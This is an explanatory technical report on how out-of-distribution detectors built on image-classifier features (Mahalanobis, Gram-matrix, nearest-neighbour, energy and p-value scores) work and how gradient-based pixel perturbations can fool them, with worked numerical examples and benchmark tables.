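# Adversarial Manipulation of Out-of-Distribution Detectors Built on Network Features

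## What these detectors are for and what an attacker can change

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that runs alongside a trained neural network and flags inputs unlike the network's training data. Inputs of the kind the network learned to handle are "in-distribution", and the rest are OOD. Most research on these detectors uses image classifiers. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled pictures, then assigns every picture it receives to one of those classes, even if the picture belongs in none of them. When the detector flags an input, the system can hold back the classifier's answer. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, mention a warning or a human taking over as the likely next step.

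*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a traffic-sign classifier that receives a picture of a mailbox. The classifier has no class for mailboxes, so it labels the picture as some sign, such as a stop sign. A working detector flags the picture, and the system ignores the label. If an attacker alters the picture very slightly so that the detector accepts it, the system acts on a stop sign that is not there. An attacker can also slightly alter a picture of a real stop sign so that the detector flags it, and the system then rejects the picture and does not stop. In both cases the attacker changes only the pixels, not the network's weights, the detector's stored statistics or its threshold.

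### From a picture to a score

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it and passes new numbers on. The numbers at any layer before the final output are the network's *features*. The last layer turns the final features into one number per class, the *logit*, and a function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

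$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Tripling them to 6, 3 and 0 raises the first class to 95%. The exponential in the softmax makes high confidence easy to reach, and because the probabilities sum to one over the known classes, no probability is left for "none of these".

A classifier can be highly confident about inputs that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of its chosen class was 91%. That figure is meaningless as a measure of confidence, but real digits tended to get even higher values, so ranking inputs by their top probability still separated digits from noise fairly well. The problem remains a decade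 later. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, still cite confident predictions on unfamiliar or nonsensical inputs as a reason to have detectors.

Many detectors are *post-hoc*, meaning that an engineer adds them to a finished network without retraining it. Some use only the logits or the softmax probabilities. The *feature-statistics detectors* discussed here instead compare an input's internal features with statistics of training-data features. The best-known example is the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from class averages. These detectors rely on the hypothesis, as Yahiaoui and colleagues state it, that in-distribution inputs gather in a typical region of feature space and OOD inputs tend to fall farther away.

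Whatever goes into it, the detector boils an input $x$ down to one number, the OOD score $S(x)$, which is higher when the input looks less like the training data. A threshold $\lambda$ turns the number into a decision:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise accept it.}$$

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that much later work relies on, writes the rule this way. Some papers, including Stoica and colleagues', give in-distribution inputs the high scores. This report flips the signs of those scores and swaps the names of the attacks to match.

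### Two ways to count mistakes

A detector might give four in-distribution pictures scores of 11, 12, 13 and 16, and four OOD pictures scores of 14, 15, 17 and 18. With the threshold at 13.8, it flags all four OOD pictures and the in-distribution picture that scored 16. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 16.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the OOD pictures that scored 14 and 15.

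The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. The eight pictures form 16 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution picture. The OOD pictures with scores of 14 and 15 each outscore three of the in-distribution pictures, and those with scores of 17 and 18 outscore all four. The OOD picture therefore has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing would give 50%.

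Suppose an attacker lowers each OOD score by 4.5, to 9.5, 10.5, 12.5 and 13.5. None of the four now reaches the threshold. The OOD picture has the higher score in only 5 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC falls to 31%. Values below 50% are common in the literature on attacks. They mean that the altered OOD pictures mostly seem *more* typical of the training data than real in-distribution pictures do. The false alarm rate is still 25% because the attacker didn't change the in-distribution pictures, so an operator who monitors only that rate wouldn't notice the attack.

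"FPR95" is the false positive rate at a threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, so its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate of a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for the share of inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as in-distribution. AUROC does not depend on which inputs count as positive, provided the sign of the score is right.

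### Near and far

Some OOD inputs are harder to detect than others. CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, such as flowers, fish, household devices and trees. CIFAR-10 has ten other classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 is *near-OOD* because its objects are new but its photographs look much the same, as both datasets come from the same larger collection. SVHN is *far-OOD*, since its pictures differ in both content and appearance.

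Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group for CIFAR-100, and handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and scenes in the far group. They also removed pictures whose content overlapped with the training classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same groups. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that "near" in meaning is hard to define, so the benchmark sorts the datasets for ImageNet by how difficult they are for detectors.

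In 2021 the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD detection was wide. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reported that the best earlier AUROC for a CIFAR-100 network was about 85% on CIFAR-10 and close to 99% on SVHN. Fort and colleagues raised the near-OOD figure to 96% by fine-tuning a large network pretrained on a much larger set of images. They also sorted images themselves as a human benchmark and reached about 96%, though they did not claim this was the best a person could do. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and gave it the names of the outlier classes as a hint. A more recent CLIP-based detector, in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), still has this gap.

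| Detector, with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data | AUROC on CIFAR-10 (near) | AUROC on SVHN (far) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability, ResNet-18 network | 78.5% | 78.4% | Yahiaoui and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis score, ResNet-18 network | 55.9% | 70.7% | Yahiaoui and colleagues |
| Correlations between features, ResNet-18 network | 49.4% | 95.6% | Yahiaoui and colleagues |
| CLIP, given the outlier class names (2021) | 94.8% | 99.6% | Fort and colleagues |
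| CLIP-based detector (2026) | 84.2% | 99.4% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |

Results vary by detector and dataset even among the ResNet-18 rows, which all concern the same modest type of network. The detector built on feature correlations is excellent on house numbers but no better than chance on CIFAR-10. The top softmax probability does equally well on both, so the labels "near" and "far" don't reliably predict how a particular detector will perform. The Mahalanobis score reaches only 56% here, while Fort and colleagues reached 96% with the same score because they used a different network. The effect of an attack therefore has to be measured against the clean AUROC for the same network, detector and dataset, since a fall to 40% is a large effect from 96% but a small one from 50%.

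### The size of a change, and how an attacker finds one

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change $\delta$ to an input that someone has calculated in order to make a model fail. The *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$ limits its size, usually through the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$B(x, \varepsilon) = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i, \text{ and } x + \delta \text{ is a valid image}\}$$

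Digital pictures commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so they write attack budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 1/255 lets an attacker change every value by one step, and a budget of 8/255 allows eight steps, about 3% of the range.

The norm limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. A CIFAR picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker may shift all of them. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) enlarged CIFAR pictures to 384 by 384 pixels to suit a larger network, which gives the attacker 442,368 values to shift. With the same limit of 1/255 per value, the total change can then be twelve times as large in straight-line distance, so two papers with the same limit may allow total changes of different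 sizes.

Random changes of this size rarely do much. The attacker wants the direction that matters, and the gradient $\nabla_x S(x)$ supplies it: for each pixel value, it tells how fast the score rises as that value rises. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget in one step. To lower the score,

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x)\big)$$

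and a plus sign in place of the minus raises it. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, no change within the budget could do better. It is not linear, so the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide by the end of a full step.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x_t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

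The projection $\Pi$ brings the picture back within the budget after each step. If a pixel value starts at 100 and the budget is eight brightness levels, the value must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step raises it to 110, the projection lowers it to 108. Chen and colleagues began from a random point within the budget and took ten steps, while Stoica and colleagues took 40.

Repeating the gradient step makes the attack stronger. When Lorenz and colleagues attacked the labels of a CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, FGSM succeeded on 59% of pictures and PGD on 99.9%. For that reason, they advise against using FGSM to test robustness, and a detector tested only against the one-step version has faced only a weak attack. Papers use these names inconsistently, though. The attack that Fort calls the fast gradient sign method runs for 30 steps, which puts it closer to PGD in strength.

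### Direction, target and knowledge

Two attacks with the same budget can test quite different things, and mixing them up is the easiest way to misread this literature.

The harm depends on the direction of the attack. A *score-lowering attack* makes an OOD input look in-distribution, as with the mailbox. A *score-raising attack* makes an in-distribution input look OOD, as with the rejected stop sign. Chen and colleagues noted that earlier work had concentrated on disguised OOD inputs, and they claimed to be the first to consider disguised in-distribution ones. Score-raising makes the system err on the side of caution, but whether that makes it less harmful depends on the consequences of rejection. An attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can also lead operators to ignore it. Stoica and colleagues report that some detectors that become more robust to one kind of attack remain weak against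 the other.

An attacker can target the classifier or the detector. A *classifier-only attack* raises the classifier's loss until the predicted label changes, without using the OOD score. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors against such attacks. A detector that flags the attacked inputs does so because the attack happened to disturb its score, so its success does not show how it would perform against someone trying to keep that score low. The formulas above describe attacks on the score itself. Attackers can also target the classifier and the detector together, or change the score while keeping the label fixed. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the detector or defence it has to defeat.

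Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a "white-box" attack, which Chen and colleagues assume, the attacker has the network's weights and the detector's parameters, meaning the stored means, covariances and any weights that combine the layers, and can compute the gradient of the score exactly. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker has neither and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A plausible intermediate case is a publicly available network whose detector statistics are private. Keeping the statistics private may protect the detector less than it seems to, because they summarize training features, and anyone with the network and similar pictures can compute a rough copy. How useful that copy is to an attacker has to be tested. The classifier-only attacks of Lorenz and colleagues don't test this, since they use the network's weights but don't try to estimate the detector.

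Full access is the strongest assumption, and results under it describe a worst case. They do not estimate how often real attackers succeed.

### What "robust" means, and the assumption underneath

Chen and colleagues turned all this into a definition. Let $P$ be the in-distribution data and $Q$ the OOD data. In the notation used here, the robust detection error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P} \max_{\delta \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \mathbf{1}[S(x+\delta) \ge \lambda] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q} \max_{\delta \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \mathbf{1}[S(x+\delta) < \lambda]\Big)$$

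The left-hand term is the share of in-distribution inputs that some allowed change would cause the detector to flag, and the right-hand term is the share of OOD inputs that some allowed change would cause it to accept. Each input has a *reachable range*, the set of scores an attacker can give it within the budget, and the detector is safe on that input only if the whole range lies on the correct side of the threshold. In the eight-picture example, the ordinary error is 12.5%, half of the 25% false alarm rate. If an attacker can move every score by 4.5 in either direction, the robust error is 100%, because every in-distribution picture can reach the threshold of 13.8 and every OOD picture can drop below it.

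Nobody can try every allowed change to a picture, so in practice researchers run an attack and count its successes. Chen and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on the true error. A successful attack proves that a detector is fragile, but an attack may fail just because it is weak.

The definition also assumes that a small perturbation doesn't change an input's true status, so the altered mailbox is still OOD and the altered stop sign is still in-distribution. This is hard to dispute for changes of one brightness step, since a person would give the picture the same label. Zhang and colleagues treat natural changes the same way, counting a blurry picture of a dog as a dog and as in-distribution. The assumption gets weaker as the change gets larger. One attack used by Lorenz and colleagues rewrites an 8-by-8-pixel patch of a CIFAR picture with no limit on the size of the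 change, and the result is plainly visible.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag pictures that have been altered to fool the classifier. Taken literally, "out of distribution" means improbable under the training data, and a picture with calculated noise added is improbable however ordinary it looks. Lorenz and colleagues accept that attacked pictures are altered versions of in-distribution data, but they argue that the classifier attends to different parts of the picture after an attack, and they score detectors on how well they flag such pictures. Chen and colleagues hold that pictures with small perturbations aimed at the classifier should count as in-distribution. If a detector flags a stop sign that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier, it is correct by Lorenz and colleagues' standard but raises a false alarm by Chen and colleagues' standard.

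## How out-of-distribution scores are computed from features

Before a feature-statistics detector can score a new image, an engineer must run the training images through the trained network and store statistics of their features.

Detectors that use only the network's output can skip this step. The simplest takes the top softmax probability and reverses its sign, so that low confidence gives a high OOD score. The *energy* score, which Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take as their starting point, uses all the logits:

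$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is often 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 then give a score of −2.41. Adding 3 to every logit lowers the score to −5.41 but leaves the softmax probabilities at 67%, 24% and 9%. The energy score therefore uses the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. But for a CIFAR-10 classifier it is still computed from only ten logits, whereas the layer before them in a typical ResNet has 512 features.

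### Channel means and standard deviations

A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position in a picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a *channel*, with high values where the filter's pattern appears. If $F_{j,i}$ is the value of channel $j$ at position $i$, and the grid has $P$ positions, the channel's mean and standard deviation are

$$m_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} F_{j,i}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} (F_{j,i} - m_j)^2}$$

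In 2019 Quintanilha and colleagues built a detector from these two numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) describes the detector as feeding the means and standard deviations of many channels into a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts the sum into a probability. That probability is the OOD score. The detector stores the weights, and an engineer needs example OOD pictures to fit them. Sastry and Oore object that these weights don't transfer, so the engineer has to fit new ones for every combination of network, training data and expected OOD data.

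*Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses only the mean of each channel and subtracts that channel's average over the training data. Many networks already store these averages because their batch normalization layers record them during training. A small classifier such as a logistic regression then combines the differences into one score.

Averaging a channel's values over all positions loses information. A channel with the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 has the same mean as one with four 2s, although the first responds strongly at one position and the second weakly everywhere. The standard deviation (3.46 versus 0) and the maximum (8 versus 2) distinguish them. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, argue that most post-hoc detectors lose useful information because they start from features that the network has already averaged, so they bring back the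 variance and the maximum. Yahiaoui and colleagues summarize each channel by its maximum, its minimum and the fraction of positions where it is active. In a two-dimensional plot of these summaries, CIFAR-10 pictures formed compact clusters that matched the ten classes. This shows that the summaries have a typical region for each class, but a detector also needs OOD pictures to fall outside those regions, which the plot does not show.

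### Distance from the class averages

The Mahalanobis score dates from 2018, when Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it for both of the tasks in their title. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes for picture $x$ at some layer. From $N$ training pictures, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, the detector stores one mean per class and a single covariance matrix that all the classes share:

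$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together. For a new picture, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$d_c(x) = \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c d_c(x)$$

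Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a class has mean (2, 0). The points (4, 0) and (2, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from that mean. Because the features are independent, the formula divides each squared difference by the variance of its feature. The first point gets $2^2/4 = 1$ and the second gets $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The second point scores higher because a difference of 2 is four standard deviations for the second feature but only one for the first.

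The score has a probabilistic reading. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the logarithm of the density of class $c$ at $\phi(x)$ equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c(x)$ plus a constant, so the smallest distance marks the class under which the picture is most probable. Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by expanding that distance:

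$$-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The remaining terms are a linear function of the features, which is what the last layer of a softmax classifier computes. Gaussian features with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't follow, and Lee and colleagues say only that the features of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

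The derivation also helps explain why the features can contain information that the output lacks. The term that cancels, $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x)$, grows as the features move away from the origin in any direction. Although this term does not affect which class is most probable, it strongly affects whether any class is plausible.

Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data. A layer with 2,048 features has a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries, and Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc warned in 2022 that the estimates become unstable with only one to five thousand examples per class. Inverting the matrix amplifies errors in the smallest estimated variances, because those directions get the largest weight in the distance. Sharing one matrix among all classes reduces the problem by pooling the data, but assumes that every class has the same spread.

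### Repairs to the Mahalanobis score

Some features vary a great deal without telling the classes apart. In 2021 Ren and colleagues proposed the *Relative Mahalanobis* score to discount them, mainly for near-OOD inputs. The detector stores a second, "background" mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, computed from all training pictures without regard to class, and subtracts the distance to the background:

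$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - \big(\phi(x)-\mu_0\big)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

In the two-point example, let the background mean be (0, 0) and the background variances 9 and 1. The point (4, 0) has a background distance of $16/9 \approx 1.78$, so its relative score is $1 - 1.78 = -0.78$. The point (2, 2) has a background distance of $4/9 + 4 \approx 4.44$ and a relative score of 11.56. So far, subtracting the background distance has not changed the ranking.

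Adding a third feature shows how the relative score can help. This feature is independent of the other two and has mean 0 and variance 1 both within the class and in the background. If a picture has the features (4, 0, 5), the third feature adds 25 to each distance. The plain score rises from 1 to 26, well above the 16 of the point (2, 2, 0), while the relative score stays at −0.78. This is an improvement if the third feature measures something like brightness. But if an OOD picture is unusual only in that feature, the relative score misses it.

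In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined why the plain Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and badly on others. If the features within a class are Gaussian and there are about a thousand of them, nearly all the feature vectors in that class have almost the same length. In SwinV2-B, a strong ImageNet classifier, the lengths varied far more than a Gaussian would allow, both within and between classes. The classes also differed in their spread, which contradicts the score's assumption that they share one covariance. A differently trained network, on which the score was already known to work well, satisfied both assumptions quite closely.

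The violations matter because on SwinV2-B the score largely followed the length of the feature vector. Images with short vectors got low OOD scores whether they were in-distribution or not. Plain black or single-coloured images hardly activate the network, so their vectors are short and the detector accepted them, though they should be among the easiest OOD inputs to detect. In tests on 17 types of synthetic image, the plain score failed 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a CLIP-based network. A test counted as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images at a 5% false alarm rate.

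The repair is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new picture:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

Normalization turns the points (4, 0) and (2, 0) into (1, 0), so only the direction of the vector affects the score. With normalization, the number of failed tests fell to zero on both networks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes the normalized version among its detectors and notes that this version has no settings to tune.

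### Distance from individual training pictures

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It stores the features of the training pictures themselves and measures how far a new picture is from the $K$ closest ones. In the averaged form that Guglielmo and Masana use,

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big\|\phi(x) - \phi_{(i)}\big\|_2$$

where $\phi_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest stored vector. Detectors of this kind commonly normalize the features first, as in Mahalanobis++. If a class forms two separate clumps, a picture that falls in the gap between them lies near the class mean, so the Mahalanobis score may accept it, whereas the nearest-neighbour score is high because no training picture is close by.

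The detector needs extra memory and search time because it stores the features of every training image. For ImageNet, with more than a million training images and around a thousand features each, it has to store over a billion numbers. The Mahalanobis score needs about two million, for the class means and covariance matrix.

### Correlations between channels

Two pictures can have identical channel means and still differ in which channels are active *together*. Sastry and Oore built their detector on this. For each pair of channels $j$ and $k$ in a layer, they multiply the two values at every position and add up the products. The resulting table is a *Gram matrix*, which other researchers had used to capture the texture and style of pictures. An entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. (It is not a correlation coefficient in the statistician's sense, because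 nobody subtracts the means.) They also compute "higher-order" versions, in which $p$ runs from 1 to 10:

$$G^{(p)}_{jk} = \Big(\sum_{i} F_{j,i}^{\,p}\, F_{k,i}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

If one channel has the values 1, 2 and 2 and another has 1, 1 and 3, their products at each position are 1, 2 and 6. With $p=1$ the entry is the sum of these products, 9. With $p=2$ it is $\sqrt{1+4+36} \approx 6.4$, and with $p=10$ it is almost exactly 6, the largest product. Higher orders therefore give more weight to the positions where both channels respond most strongly.

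For every class, layer, order and pair of channels, the detector stores the smallest and largest entry over all training pictures that the network assigned to that class. When a new picture arrives, the network predicts a class, and the detector compares each entry $v$ with the stored range for the predicted class:

$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max \end{cases}$$

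If the stored range for the pair above were 10 to 20 at $p=1$, the value 9 would contribute a deviation of 0.1. The deviations add up to a total $\delta_l(x)$ for each layer. The detector divides this total by the layer's average deviation on held-out in-distribution pictures, so that no layer dominates merely because it has more channels, and then adds up the layers:

$$S_{\text{Gram}}(x) = \sum_{l} \frac{\delta_l(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]}$$

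Because the score depends on the predicted class, it measures whether the network's internal activity is consistent with its prediction. A picture classified as a dog should produce the same channel pairings as other dog pictures. The method needs no OOD examples, which was its main advantage over Lee and colleagues' detector in 2019. One weakness is that it uses extremes, so a single odd training picture can permanently widen a range.

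A layer with 64 channels has 2,080 distinct channel pairs, so its matrices hold 20,800 distinct entries over ten orders. Sastry and Oore summed each row and stored ranges for the sums instead. This reduces the 20,800 entries to 640 sums and changed their results by less than half a percentage point.

### Why detectors combine layers, and how they weight them

Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and whole categories. OOD pictures can be unusual at either level. Guglielmo and Masana measured an energy score at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Several layers beat the logits, but the best layer depended on the OOD data. Late layers tended to be best for new kinds of object, while some early layers did well on familiar objects with blur, noise or other corruption. Some useful layers ranked the pictures backwards, giving OOD pictures lower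 energy, and an engineer can't know which layers do this without seeing examples.

Lee and colleagues' answer was a weighted sum. Their detector averages each channel, computes a separate Mahalanobis score at the end of each block of layers, with separate means and covariances, and combines the scores:

$$S_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l \, S_{\text{Maha}}^{(l)}(x)$$

They found the weights $\alpha_l$ by fitting a logistic regression on 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 OOD images, which gives useful layers a large weight and useless ones a weight close to zero. With a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 93.9% for the final features alone to 98.4% for the ensemble. Part of that gain comes from fitting the weights on OOD images from SVHN, the same dataset used for testing.

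Real systems rarely have samples of the OOD inputs they will encounter. Lee and colleagues therefore also tuned the detector, including these weights, on in-distribution images altered with the fast gradient sign method instead of on OOD images. Performance fell little in many cases, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of their full method fell from 98.4% to 84.4% on SVHN and from 98.2% to 82.3% on LSUN, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes.

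### Turning features into a probability

*A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) treats detection as a hypothesis test. Its detector assumes that a picture belongs to a given class and computes a *p-value*, the probability that a real member of that class would look at least as unusual. A low p-value is evidence that the picture is OOD. To match the convention used here, the OOD score is one minus the p-value.

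The detector builds the p-value in stages. It first reduces each channel to its maximum and looks up how extreme that maximum is among the training pictures of the class, in either direction, which gives one p-value per channel. Next it combines the channels within each layer by *Simes's test*. With $m$ p-values sorted from smallest, $q_{(1)}$, to largest, $q_{(m)}$, the test takes

$$T_{\text{Simes}} = \min_{i} \frac{m}{i}\, q_{(i)}$$

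The method converts each layer's result into a p-value $q_l$ by comparing it with the training pictures again. It then combines the layers' p-values with *Fisher's test*, $T_{\text{Fisher}} = -2\sum_{l} \log q_l$, which is high when many of the p-values are fairly low.

Simes's test picks out one very unusual channel among many normal ones, while Fisher's picks up a mild abnormality that runs through all the layers. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 combine to 0.04 under Simes's test but, if they are independent, to 0.14 under Fisher's. Four p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.1 under Simes's test and about 0.02 under Fisher's. Haroush and colleagues tried eight combinations, and this arrangement worked best. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected an average of 96.4% of OOD pictures over 18 pairings of a network with an OOD dataset. Replacing the channel maximum with the mean lowered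 the detection rate to 91.1%, and using only the best single layer near the output lowered it to 64.7%.

Layers in a network are not independent, so the textbook tables for Fisher's test don't apply. The detector instead compares the combined statistic $t^c(x)$ with its values on $n_c$ held-out pictures $x_i$ of the class, pictures that played no part in training the network:

$$q^c(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : t^c(x_i) \ge t^c(x)\}}{n_c + 1}$$

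If 3 of 99 held-out pictures look at least as unusual as the new one, its p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 4%. A new in-distribution picture and the held-out pictures of its class are interchangeable draws from the same source, so the new one has at most a 5% chance of ranking among the most unusual 5%. The true class is unknown, but if the detector raises the alarm only when the p-value for *every* class is 5% or lower, a false alarm requires the true class's p-value to be that low, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

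Testing only the class that the network predicts is cheaper, but the guarantee is weaker. For a test at level $\alpha$, Haroush and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha\, P(\text{correct prediction}) + P(\text{wrong prediction})$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the limit is 9.75%.

The guarantee covers only unmodified in-distribution inputs. A picture altered to raise its score is no longer interchangeable with the held-out pictures, so the 5% limit does not apply to it. The guarantee also does not cover the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, altered or not. It does not hold if the engineer calibrates the last step on training pictures, because the network has already adapted to them. Haroush and colleagues did this in their main experiments to make them comparable with earlier work, though they report that a held-out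 set gave similar detection results.

Speed was another claimed advantage. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones and similar devices, computing the statistics took 0.93 times as long as running the network itself, compared with 2.3 times for Mahalanobis distances and 31.6 times for Gram matrices.

### Performance on unmodified data

In the 2021 comparison by Haroush and colleagues, which used older and mostly far-OOD datasets, methods based on feature statistics detected far more OOD images than a score based on the network's output. At a 5% false alarm rate, the top softmax probability detected 46.7% of OOD images on average, the Mahalanobis ensemble 86.1%, Gram matrices 94.9% and the p-value method 96.4%.

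Newer tests have given worse results. Guglielmo and Masana ran the Mahalanobis layer ensemble on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 60.4% on near-OOD and 73.9% on far-OOD data. The energy score, which needs no stored statistics, reached 87.6% and 91.2%. The ensemble's far-OOD results ranged from 99.2% on handwritten digits to 52.5% on textures. On SVHN it got 77.4%, compared with the 98.4% that Lee and colleagues reported in 2018. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Lee and colleagues used a deeper network and fitted the layer weights on SVHN pictures, but the gap shows that the older figure is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on unanticipated data.

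On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score still does well with some networks. Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available models on five OOD datasets. The table shows the percentage of OOD images each detector missed at a 5% false alarm rate, for five of those models and averaged over all 44 (lower is better).

| Network (accuracy on ImageNet) | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
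|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L14 (90.1%) | 27.0 | 22.6 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 17.7 |
| SwinV2-B (87.1%) | 43.4 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training (84.5%) | 46.5 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 25.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 (80.9%) | 72.0 | 95.9 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training (78.7%) | 54.0 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 44.5 |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 |

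The networks in the two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, but the second was trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls pictures of the same class together in feature space. With the first network, the Mahalanobis score is the best of the six detectors and the energy score is useless. With the second, the energy score is respectable and the Mahalanobis score misses almost every out-of-distribution input until normalization brings it back to 44.5%. Normalization helped on all but three of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions were trained with the "augreg" recipe, which combines data augmentation and regularization and had already produced feature vectors with well-behaved lengths. The relative score hardly improves on the plain one on average.

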